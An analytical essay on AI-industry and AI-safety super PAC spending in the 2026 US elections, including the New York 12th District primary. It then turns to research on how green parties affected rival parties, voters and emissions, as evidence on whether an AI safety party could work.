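The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went on one candidate, Alex Bores. He was running for the House in New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan that was open because Representative Jerry Nadler had decided to retire.

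Bores is a former computer engineer who worked for the data company Palantir. He has said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). In the state legislature he sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He made AI regulation central to his campaign for Congress.

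In November 2025 Leading the Future pledged to stop Bores in retaliation for that law. Public First and Larsen then defended him. By June the money itself had become an issue, and Bores was the main target when the candidates debated, according to Fortune (2026).

He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led by 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher.

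But Lasher also supported restrictions on the AI industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centers. Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Lasher told the two big AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." City & State (2026) called the AI industry the race's other main character.

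Published figures for the AI money differ because they come from different dates and count different groups:

| Account | Date in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores | Whose money it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | June 17 | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | $7.6 million | Groups with some Anthropic funding; Larsen made the pledge |
| City & State | Late June | About $18 million | About $8 million | Anthropic-linked groups and Larsen's super PAC; Leading the Future |
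| Rogelberg | June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | All pro-safety super PACs; Leading the Future |
| Sledge | October 29 | $21.3 million for and against combined | (included) | The two main networks only |
| Sataua | November 4 | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The two main networks only |

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves $13.1 million for Public First, which agrees with the roughly $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Sataua's $15 million may include money from other groups. Either way, AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him.

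People on both sides of the AI fight see this result as a victory. In Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." He thought Public First had tried and failed to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

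Other observers think Leading the Future's attacks on Bores helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The journalist Kelsey Piper also thought Bores had gained support after the attacks, and argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI.

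The polling doesn't prove this. Little-known candidates in an open race often start in single digits and rise as they campaign, and about $18 million of advertising also supported Bores. Without the attacks, he might have benefited less from backlash, but he'd also have had far less money. The networks' polls didn't settle the question either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March each network shared a poll with the publication suggesting that the network's own ads were working.

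Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, made a more convincing criticism. He suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, because Lasher's moratorium could do the industry more harm. His argument doesn't depend on why people voted as they did. The network spent $8 million opposing Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Lasher, who won, had sponsored it too.

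The primary also can't show whether Manhattan Democrats wanted AI regulation, because the two leading candidates both offered it. A voter who cared a great deal about AI safety could have found either candidate acceptable and chosen between them based on experience, endorsements or Palantir.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this seat. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals, Leading the Future that politicians who regulate AI without the industry's input will face attacks, and the other network that those politicians will have help. After the primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. It didn't, and essentially all the spending against candidates that Citation Needed lists for the network went against Bores.

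### The general election

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its network had $34 million on hand. Sledge calculated that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign finance researcher Rick Claypool told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Another possible reason for the low spending is that money tends to have more effect in primaries.

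The industry's largest spending on a close general election was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, by Sataua's count, or $5.2 million by Citation Needed's later count. Some of that money supported her in a primary runoff, which she won. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the general election 51.1% to 46.7%.

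The nickname may have contributed to this win in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had won by 16 points, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the Republican there, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. So a Democrat could evidently win a very Republican state that year without millions of dollars of AI money to campaign against.

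In Colorado's 8th District, Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had sponsored a broad AI bill in the state legislature, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Larsen's group had spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in the primary, and Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. AI safety campaigners can claim credit for this result more easily than for any other in November, but Evans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024, so a small national shift toward the Democrats would have been enough to beat him.

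Voters in North Carolina's 1st District heard a more direct argument about AI. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 on the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. In the fall, Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, led by about 3 points when she conceded. He had beaten her by a little under 2 points in 2024, and Republicans had since redrawn the district in their favor. Davis did better than in 2024 despite the new map, but many other Democrats also did better in 2026.

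Putting these races beside some others in which the two main networks took sides shows how much party mattered:

| Race | Candidate the network favored | Network | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
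| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 | Won |

Leading the Future's candidates won one of these four contests and Public First's won two. Both Democrats won, and five of the six Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th, the candidate backed by Leading the Future, which wants light AI rules, beat the candidate backed by Public First, which wants strict ones. That result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the midterms were a verdict on AI and that voters were punishing the industry.

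These are only the races that reporters singled out, and some of the money went into primaries. But most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, as Stan noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). This pattern undercuts Public First's claim after the election that the results were a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

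### The Democrats' late ads on AI

A Democratic group called Tomorrow Together campaigned on the issue more openly. Five days before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats to weaponize AI in 4 swing House races* that the group was launching $4 million of ads against Republican incumbents in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. All four incumbents had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

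The group's polls found that voters in the four districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable, and that they worried more about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centers. If that's right, candidates might be able to campaign on what AI companies are allowed to do, and not only on where they build data centers. But the group commissioned the polls and used them to promote its ads.

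Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the AI ads' effect. The ads ran for only a few days, after many people had voted by mail. Democrats could also attack the incumbents over other parts of the budget bill they had voted for, such as its cuts to health care. Even if all four had lost, it would be hard to attribute their losses to the ads.

### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told a newsletter that the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

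A group can get an impressive rate without changing a single vote. Suppose it supports 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance:

expected wins = 80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.50 = 88.4

A group that backs safe candidates can announce a success rate of 88% even if its ads had no effect. Supporting those candidates can still make sense as a way to get access to politicians, since a grateful member of Congress may take the group's calls. But the success rate doesn't show how voters responded to the ads.

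Counting races also treats spending $10,000 on a race the same as spending $10 million. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups together got what they wanted in 80 of 88 seats in the primaries, but 28% of their money went to the losing side.

Critics of the crypto and AI groups can read too much into the groups' losses. White found that the groups' side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. The groups had sided with the Republican in all nine. Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so a group that supported Republicans in close races would have lost most of them even if voters had known nothing about its donors.

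Groups also spend more on allies who are in danger of losing. For example, a super PAC might expect one ally to win by 15 points and another to lose by 6, so it spends nothing on the first and $5 million on the second. The ads add 2 points to the second candidate's margin, and she loses by 4. Someone who compared the two results would conclude that the money lost her 19 points, when it actually helped her. If a group instead abandons candidates it expects to lose, and its remaining allies do well, the same comparison can make its spending look more effective than it was.

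### How to isolate the effect of AI

A campaign group could avoid these problems by randomizing where its ads run. Tomorrow Together, for example, could have divided its four districts into a few hundred small areas and randomly assigned each one to get an ad about the vote on state AI laws, an equally expensive ad about health care, or no ad. It could have used mail or online video to target each area separately.

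Comparing the AI ad with no ad would show whether it changed votes. But almost any competent attack might lose an incumbent some votes, so comparing it with the health care ad would show whether AI was a good subject to spend money on. Another group of areas could get an ad about losing control of advanced AI, to test AI risk itself, which hardly any of the advertising in 2026 did.

The group would have to use official precinct results, because a survey would need too many people. Detecting a change of 1 percentage point in a candidate's vote share, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it's there, takes roughly:

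people per group = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

Here 0.5 is the share of voters who choose each candidate, 0.01 is the change to detect, and 2.8 comes from the two standards of certainty. A typical district poll reaches several hundred people.

For ads that have already run, researchers can compare neighboring counties in the same district that get their television from different cities. If a group bought airtime in only one of those cities, similar voters in the two counties saw different ads. This might work for some of the 2026 Senate races, but it wouldn't work in Manhattan, where everyone is in the same television market.

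Neither method would detect intimidation. If a state legislator read about Bores and dropped an AI bill, no election result would show it. The best way to detect it would be to count the AI bills legislators introduced before and after Leading the Future's threats, and compare legislators who planned to run for Congress with those who didn't.

### Did the money make candidates talk about AI?

Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and digital ads that largely left AI out. In Texas, an AI super PAC supported the Republican House candidate Chris Gober with an ad that didn't mention AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

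Leading the Future had an obvious reason to do this, since AI is unpopular. Public First's silence is more informative, because it believes the public wants AI safety and still generally chose other messages to help its candidates win.

Some Democrats may have been under pressure to keep quiet as well. Gizmodo (2026) described an op-ed in which Bores claimed that party leaders were telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. That fits Leicht's report that congressional leaders were encouraging silence. But Bores made the claim while asking voters to send a message to the AI industry, and his claim doesn't show how many candidates followed the advice.

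Other candidates spoke up because of the money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Andrews's nickname for Graham was also more effective because data center supporters were paying for Graham's ads. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

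Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, went furthest. He called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He won, even though a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent. So a candidate can endorse one of the AI safety movement's most demanding policies and still win a competitive statewide race. It's much less clear that the policy won him votes, because he tied AI closely to jobs and the cost of living, and Democrats were winning in states far less favorable to them.

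The AI money probably made it easier for candidates like these to attack the industry, since it gave them a named opponent and a dollar figure. But they had other reasons to talk about AI. Data centers were already angering voters, and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before any super PAC took an interest in his district. By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

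## How rival parties and voters responded to green parties

Kuperman's case for an AI safety party depends on big parties copying a small one that wins votes. No AI party has won enough votes to test this, but green parties have contested national elections since New Zealand's Values Party ran in 1972. Political scientists have studied whether other parties said more about the environment after greens did well, and have reached different conclusions.

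Jae-Jae Spoon, Sara Hobolt and Catherine de Vries found in 2014 that after greens did well in an election, rival parties gave the environment more space in their manifestos, the programs parties publish before elections. Left-wing parties were more likely to do this than right-wing ones. But in 2016 Tarik Abou-Chadi found that mainstream parties gave the environment less space when greens gained votes. If he's right, a successful AI safety party could make the big parties talk less about AI risk.

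### How similar data gave opposite answers

Both studies used the Manifesto Project, whose coders break manifestos into short statements and sort them into 56 categories. Abou-Chadi took 521 manifestos by mainstream parties in 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011. For each one he looked at the share of statements that favored environmental protection and the share that favored industrial productivity, which he treated as the opposing goal. From these he calculated two numbers:

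salience = environment share + productivity share

position = (environment share − productivity share) ÷ (environment share + productivity share)

If 6% of a manifesto favors environmental protection and 2% favors productivity, salience is 8% and position is (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5. If the shares fall to 3% and 1% at the next election, salience halves but position stays at 0.5. Researchers can therefore distinguish a party that says less about the issue from one that has changed its position.

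Abou-Chadi then tested whether either measure changed with the greens' vote share at the previous election. He controlled for what the party's last manifesto had said, the party's size, whether it was in government, the country's wealth, and the rise in environmental concern after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. When greens had gained votes, salience fell, but position didn't change significantly.

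The salience measure looks odd, since a party that stopped writing about factories would seem to be neglecting the environment. But Abou-Chadi still found a decline when he counted only statements in favor of environmental protection, as Spoon and colleagues had done.

He thinks the most important difference is that he used party fixed effects, which compare each party only with itself at other elections. Some invented numbers show why this can reverse the answer:

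| Country | Election | Green vote at the previous election | Share of a big party's manifesto on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier | 8% | 10% |
| A | Later | 10% | 9% |
| B | Earlier | 2% | 4% |
| B | Later | 4% | 3% |

In each country, the big party wrote less about the environment after the greens gained. Pooling all four rows hides this and shows big parties writing more about the environment where greens are strong. Perhaps people in country A care more about the environment, which helps the greens and also gives every other party a reason to discuss it. Fixed effects remove lasting differences like this between countries.

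Abou-Chadi's comparison can't rule out a hidden factor that comes and goes. If a chemical spill raised the green vote at one election and the public had moved on by the next, big parties would write less about the environment after a good result for the greens, even if they had no plan to play it down. Abou-Chadi finds it implausible that a hidden factor would raise the green vote and lower attention to the environment at the same time, but he measures the green vote one election earlier, so a passing scare could do both. His comparison is still more convincing than one that mixes different countries.

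### Why a rival might go quiet

Abou-Chadi's explanation is issue ownership. He used surveys from Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden that asked people to name their country's most important problems and the party best able to handle them. Among people who put the environment first or second, 42% named a green party as the most competent. A big party that campaigned on the environment would draw attention to an issue where many voters preferred a rival. It also couldn't easily win those voters by taking a different position, since nearly everyone wants clean air and water.

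On immigration, by contrast, only 16% of people who ranked the issue first or second named a radical right party as the most competent. Voters also disagree about immigration, so a big party can attract some of them by changing its position. When radical right parties gained votes, mainstream parties wrote more about multiculturalism (the nearest subject the data covered) and became more hostile to it. Those on the right and those that had just lost votes moved furthest, but center-left parties moved too.

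Besides ownership, the two cases differ in which voters mainstream parties can win. Many Europeans are left-wing on the economy and conservative on immigration, so a center-right party can win them from the left by talking about immigration. Talking about the environment offers no comparable gain. Abou-Chadi also found signs that the radical right did better at the next election when mainstream parties stressed immigration, so that emphasis may be partly a cause of the radical right's success as well as a response to it.

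He found the same pattern for the greens, who tended to gain after mainstream parties stressed the environment. This is reassuring for his main finding, because the pattern would push the result the opposite way. It also suggests that mainstream parties had good reason to keep quiet about the environment.

Being the most trusted party on an issue doesn't help a party much if few voters care about that issue. The Conversation's *Drowned out by the Corbyn effect* reported that before the 2017 British election, 51% of people in one poll named the Greens as the party best able to handle the environment, while 19% named Labour. But only 5% to 7% thought the environment was among the country's most important issues. The Greens won 1.6% of the vote.

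### Green votes or public concern?

By the 2019 general election, at least a quarter of British voters were naming the environment among the top three issues in YouGov's regular polls. Labour and the Conservatives both went further on climate change than at any earlier general election. The Greens won less than 3% of the vote, so their support was probably not the main reason. But they had won about 12% in that spring's European Parliament election, which may have worried Labour.

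A later analysis of 292 mainstream party manifestos, from ten Western European countries between 1990 and 2022, also suggests that the parties were responding to public concern. It counted only statements about climate change and compared them with surveys asking people to name their country's two most important issues. Attention to climate had a correlation of 0.62 with public concern and 0.2 with the green vote, where 1 is a perfect match. Once the analysis accounted for public concern, the green vote no longer made a significant difference.

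Climate statements increased sharply after 2018, as the Fridays for Future school strikes spread across Europe. Center-left parties gave climate more than 8% of their manifestos on average from 2019. The strikes may well have contributed. But the analysis compared time periods and did not measure the size of the strikes in each country, and the UN climate panel had also published an alarming report in October 2018.

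Controlling for public concern can hide a green party's contribution. If a green party spends ten years persuading people to worry about the climate and other parties then respond to that worry, researchers who use this control will miss the green party's part in the change. Abou-Chadi left public concern out of his analysis because what parties campaign on affects what voters worry about. But researchers who leave it out may credit green parties with changes that would have happened without them.

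Other research has reached conflicting conclusions. Kalatzi Pantera, of the University of Essex, argued in a study presented at a 2022 conference that only green parties' success pushes rivals to emphasize the environment. A doctoral thesis from the same university reports that mainstream parties say less about the environment when greens gain support and more in response to a mainstream competitor. That would make sense if big parties avoid competing with greens on the environment but are willing to compete with each other on it.

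Manifestos also show only what parties promise. In *Green electoral performance and national climate change commitment*, Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez (2023) instead measured governments' commitment by their climate-related spending, using figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They wrote that earlier research suggests green parties' electoral success should increase this commitment directly, because green representatives push for it. If so, greens could influence budgets even if big parties avoided talking about the environment during campaigns.

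This disagreement matters to AI campaigners deciding whether to form a party. If big parties respond to lost votes, a new party has to take votes from them. But if they respond mostly to public concern, a protest movement might achieve as much without running candidates.

### When co-optation hurts the greens

When a big party takes up a small party's issue, Meguid's theory predicts that the small party will lose votes. Grant and Tilley at first found no sign of this. Across all the elections they studied, green parties did about equally well whether the big parties adopted green positions, opposed them or ignored them.

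They suspected that the answer depended on how established the greens were. Most of the elections Meguid studied took place in the 1980s and 1990s, when green parties were new. So Grant and Tilley took the 217 elections that a green party contested, counted how many national elections it had fought, and checked whether a big party's adoption of green positions had a different effect on older parties. Their estimates imply:

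effect on the green vote, in points = −1.38 + 0.44 × number of elections contested

Co-optation by rival parties is associated with a loss of about 0.9 percentage points at a green party's first election, which is large for parties that averaged 3.8% of the vote. It is associated with almost no change at the party's third election and a gain of about 2.1 points at its eighth.

Democratic Audit's *When are Green parties successful?* (2018) argues that when a big party takes up environmental protection, the effect on a green party depends on how well voters know the green party. A new green party lacks the credibility to establish the issue as its own, so a big party can take it over. After three or four elections, voters link the issue with the greens, whose name reminds them of it. A big party that praises environmental protection then makes the issue seem more important and respectable,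 which leads some voters to choose the greens.

The evidence for the later gain is stronger than the evidence for the early loss, which meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. The estimate of the gain may still be too high. Green parties that lost their voters to a big party and folded never reached an eighth election, so the data on older parties cover only the survivors. Big parties may also adopt green positions when the public is worried about the environment, and that worry would help an established green party even if the big parties' positions stayed the same.

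Grant and Tilley's result fits fairly well with Abou-Chadi's. A big party may be able to adopt a young party's issue safely before the young party owns it. Once the small party owns the issue, a big party that talks about it helps its rival, so silence is safer. This is only a guess at how the findings fit together, because Abou-Chadi didn't test whether big parties responded differently to young and old greens. Anyone with his data could check it by adding the age of each green party.

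### The conservative reaction in Germany

Voters also respond to new parties, some by moving away from them. *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash* (Arend, Ellger and Valentim, 2025) measured support for Germany's main conservative force, the Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU), after greens entered state parliaments.

German states elect their parliaments at different times but vote in federal elections on the same day. Arend and colleagues could therefore compare counties in states where the greens had just won the 5% needed to enter the state parliament with counties in states where they hadn't. A recession or scandal that helped the Christian Democrats everywhere would raise their vote in both groups.

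A study of German elections from 1969 to 2017 found that green entry raised the Christian Democrats' vote by 1.30 to 1.56 percentage points at the next federal election. The researchers then matched each county with others that had similar economies, past results and histories of green success. They couldn't find good matches in eastern Germany. In the west, the best-matched comparisons gave an increase of 1.29 to 1.37 points, and the effect had faded by the federal election after that.

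The study covers many counties but few states. Counties in the same state all got green legislators at the same time, so they aren't independent tests. When Arend and colleagues required matched counties to share three elections of history instead of one, fewer counties qualified and the effect was no longer statistically significant. An effect of slightly over a point is still plausible, and would be about as large as incumbents' advantage in German elections.

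The Christian Democrats' gains seem to have come from the center-left Social Democrats and from higher turnout. A separate survey followed more than 41,000 people over several decades. When greens first entered a state's parliament, its residents became two percentage points more likely to start identifying with the Christian Democrats. The change was clearest among people who hadn't identified with any party before.

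Arend and colleagues think the greens' behavior provoked this reaction more than their policies did. The early German Greens described themselves as an "anti-party party." After entering the federal parliament in 1983, they rotated their seats among members, ignored the dress code, and brought knitting needles, flowers and banners into the chamber. Richard Stücklen of the CSU said their casual clothes violated the dignity of the house.

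A 1983 election survey asked people what they liked and disliked about each party. Those who disliked how the Greens behaved were 13 points more likely to intend to vote for the Christian Democrats, but those who disliked the Greens' policies were no more likely to do so. On a scale from −5 to +5, Christian Democratic voters also rated the Greens almost a point lower after the election than before it, although the Greens hadn't yet had time to change any laws.

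But people can fear a policy before it becomes law. The Christian Democrats warned voters about an alliance between the Social Democrats and the Greens, so anyone who took the warning seriously had a policy reason to resent the Greens' arrival. Conservatives may also have been more bothered by knitting in parliament without changing their vote over it. Arend and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational. A better test would show everyone the same party program, presented to some by conventional politicians and to others by protesters with banners, and compare how the two groups planned to vote.

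They also looked at opinion polls from 12 Western European countries and found that the main center-right party tended to gain after greens entered the national parliament. But they don't expect every new party to cause a backlash. For example, they think Volt, a pro-European liberal party that stays close to the political mainstream, probably wouldn't.

The moderate, centrist party that Kuperman proposes would look more like Volt than the early Greens. It would probably frighten fewer voters, but it might have trouble getting noticed. Supporters who thought a catastrophe was close might not want to behave moderately. If the party became known for blockading data centers, the Christian Democrats' gains suggest that the more conservative major party could benefit for an election or so.

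### Green candidates and the Democratic platform

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries with several parties in parliament. For the United States, Kuperman's *The case for an AI safety political party in the US* cites a study that linked Green candidacies in competitive elections to a pro-environmental shift in the Democratic Party's platform. Kuperman doesn't say how large the shift was. When Seth Herd asked how far the Greens had advanced their agenda, Kuperman went further and said the study had demonstrated an effect, though he admitted that the case wasn't airtight.

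An association like this could arise without any pressure from the Greens, because Green candidates are more likely to run where many people care about the environment, and Democrats in those places already have a reason to talk about it. A researcher could test whether the Greens had an effect by comparing places where a Green candidate barely collected enough signatures to get on the ballot with places where one barely fell short. Voters in the two groups should be similar, so if Democrats moved further on the environment where the Green got on the ballot, the candidate probably contributed.

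Kuperman also suggests that Jill Stein, the Green presidential candidate, influenced the Green New Deal that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2019. Stein had campaigned on a plan with the same name in 2012, but the columnist Thomas Friedman had used the phrase in 2007. The idea became prominent among Democrats after young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018. The movement supported candidates in Democratic primaries rather than competing as a rival party.

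Democrats had some reason to worry about losing voters to the Greens. In 2016 Stein won more votes than Trump's margin of victory in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The Greens may also have kept the Green New Deal alive while few Democrats were interested. But this evidence isn't enough to show that Green candidates changed the Democrats' positions, and Kuperman's plan for an American AI party depends heavily on that kind of influence.

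### Would a new party own AI risk?

On Abou-Chadi's account, whether big parties would copy an AI safety party or avoid the issue depends on how much people disagree about it and which party voters associate with it.

AI policy already divides politicians more openly than climate did in the European manifestos. The study of those 292 manifestos found that mainstream parties almost never argued against climate protection, although a few rejected particular measures. American politicians, by contrast, argue in public about whether to regulate AI at all. Preventing a disaster is a valence issue, but the choice of laws looks more like immigration, on which parties take opposing positions. Some big parties would therefore probably oppose what the new party proposes.

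No party clearly owns AI risk. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether voters would trust a new party on it more than they trust the Democrats or Republicans. A party with "AI safety" in its name might quickly become the party people associate with the issue, but it would take longer to convince them that it could handle a national emergency.

That should make co-optation easy. If Grant and Tilley's pattern held in the US, which their data don't cover, a big party could take the issue from a new AI party at any of the new party's first three elections. Three presidential elections span eight years, longer than the single term that Herd and Kuperman think may be decisive, so an AI party would be most vulnerable throughout the period they care about. Herd and Kuperman might not mind, as long as the big party adopted the program and not only the slogan.

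Green parties did better in countries that got more of their electricity from nuclear power, which gave people something nearby to protest against. Grant and Tilley estimate that going from a country with little nuclear power to one with a lot (two standard deviations) added 1.4 points to the green vote. Data centers could similarly help an AI party win its first voters. But the greens wanted to close the nuclear plants themselves, whereas driving a data center out of town does little about AI risk.

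Unemployment had the opposite effect, lowering the green vote by about 2 points for a similar increase, possibly because people see environmental protection as a luxury when jobs are scarce. An AI party might gain from layoffs if AI caused them, because it could blame the technology. But most of its new supporters would want help with jobs, which big parties could offer without regulating advanced AI.

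The British Greens' recent rise shows that votes for a small party can be hard to interpret. Toke's *How did the Rise of the Green Party Happen?* cites a forecast that the party could win more than 60 seats at Westminster. Toke attributes the party's success partly to Labour's break with the left, worsened by disagreements over Israel and Gaza, and to the lack of a well-organized left-wing alternative. To win those voters back, Labour might change its foreign policy and leave its environmental policy alone.

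An AI safety party that also campaigned on many other issues would have the same problem. A broad platform could attract more voters, but the big parties would find it harder to tell how many of those voters supported it because of AI.

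## What green parties changed in office

Manifestos and election results matter to campaigners only if they change policy. Greens have governed nationally or regionally in several European countries, usually as the smaller partner in a coalition, so researchers can check what happened to pollution, budgets and laws while they were in office.

### Green ministers and national emissions

The broadest comparison covers 21 rich democracies from 1990 to 2018. It sorts parties into ten families, such as green, social democratic and conservative, and tests whether greenhouse gas emissions per person changed after a family gained or lost cabinet posts. Only green parties' participation in government was clearly associated with lower emissions.

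Each extra percentage point of cabinet posts held by greens went with a fall of 15.5 kilograms per person. One minister in a cabinet of 20 is five percentage points:

5 × 15.5 = 77.5 kg less per person

Western Europeans emitted very roughly 12 tonnes each per year for much of this period, so one green minister would cut emissions by less than 1%, and five would cut them by about 3%. The estimate for a social democratic minister was only 3.5 kg, and it didn't hold up in further tests.

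One explanation is that greens are young parties that still organize around their founding cause, while older parties have come to care more about their own survival. If that's right, a party founded on AI safety might push harder for it in office than a big party that adopted the issue.

The estimate could overstate or understate the greens' effect. Because policies take time to work, the analysis allowed a delay of one to four years between a new cabinet and its effect on emissions, and used whichever delay best fitted each country's data. The average for greens was about two and a half years. Trying several delays and keeping the best makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. The analysis also held fossil fuel use constant, although burning less coal, oil and gas is the main way to cut emissions, so it may have missed much of what green ministers achieved.

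Two earlier studies cited by Clegg and Galindo-Gutierrez had conflicting results. Christoph Knill and colleagues found that green coalition partners made no difference to environmental policy in rich countries between 1970 and 2000, while Olle Folke found that greens improved environmental performance in Swedish local government. Folke's evidence is better at separating cause from coincidence, because he compared councils where a party had narrowly won a seat with councils where it had narrowly missed one. But he measured performance with survey-based rankings, and a town council has different powers from a national cabinet.

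### A Green premier in Baden-Württemberg

Countries with green ministers probably also have more voters who care about the environment, and those voters might have gotten stricter policies anyway. An unexpected election result in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state in southwestern Germany, let researchers separate the effect of having greens in office from the effect of voters' views.

A poll in Baden-Württemberg that began the day before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 11, 2011, put the right-wing parties ahead by 48% to 43%. In the state election sixteen days after the accident, the Greens won 24.2% of the vote, and they soon formed a coalition with the Social Democrats. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of any German state, ending 58 years of Christian Democratic leadership in Baden-Württemberg.

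Potrafke and Wüthrich (2020), in *Green governments*, estimated what would have happened in Baden-Württemberg without the Green government that took office in 2011. They built a "synthetic" Baden-Württemberg from a weighted average of other German states, choosing the weights to match the real state's record before 2011. They took any later gap between the two as the government's effect, and repeated the exercise for the other states to judge whether that gap could be due to chance.

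By 2015, having a green party in office had no detectable effect on carbon dioxide emissions or on the share of energy that came from coal, oil or renewables as a whole. Wind power grew more slowly than in the synthetic state used for comparison, a weighted average of other states in which conservative Bavaria counted for 95%. The gap was larger than for any other state tested, but with so few states that would happen by chance about one time in nine.

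Potrafke and Wüthrich think the Greens' own principles made it harder to build wind turbines. Conservationists opposed turbines because they threatened bats and red kites, a bird of prey. The Greens had also promised citizens more say in decisions, which meant listening to people who didn't want turbines nearby. Many projects needed support from towns and counties, where the Greens usually lacked a majority.

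The same government changed schools quickly. It paid secondary schools to become "community schools," where children of all abilities learn together. There were 42 community schools in the first year and 89 in the second. The number of students in comprehensive schools rose far above the estimate for the synthetic state. So the government could carry out a program when it had the legal power and willing local partners.

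Five years may be too short to judge the Greens' energy policy, since power plants and wind farms take years to plan and build. Other states probably also became greener after Fukushima, which would hide some of the party's effect. The result is good evidence against a large, fast cut in emissions, but it doesn't rule out a small or slow one.

### Cleaner air and lower output

A larger German study, *Walking the Talk?* (Koetter and Popov, 2025), did find lower emissions, using three decades of regional data. When the Greens gained influence in a county, the main change was a fall in air pollutants that harm people's health right away. When they joined a state government, only greenhouse gases fell.

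*Green talk or Green walk*, an early set of slides by Koetter, gives rough figures by pollutant. In counties where the Greens were one of the two strongest parties, combined emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide were about 5% lower, and particulates were about 9% lower. With Greens in the state government, carbon dioxide was about 4% lower and particulates hardly changed. These correlations were preliminary. Carbon dioxide was also lower in strongly Green counties, so the county and state results differed less clearly than in the later paper.

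A study of one state over five years could easily miss a 4% cut, so the findings from Baden-Württemberg don't necessarily contradict this.

Koetter and Popov think emissions fell mainly because companies produced less, rather than because they used energy more efficiently. People who live near a factory get cleaner air either way. But if a factory elsewhere makes the goods instead, the climate may gain nothing. AI regulation has a similar weakness, since a company can move a dangerous project to another country without making it any safer.

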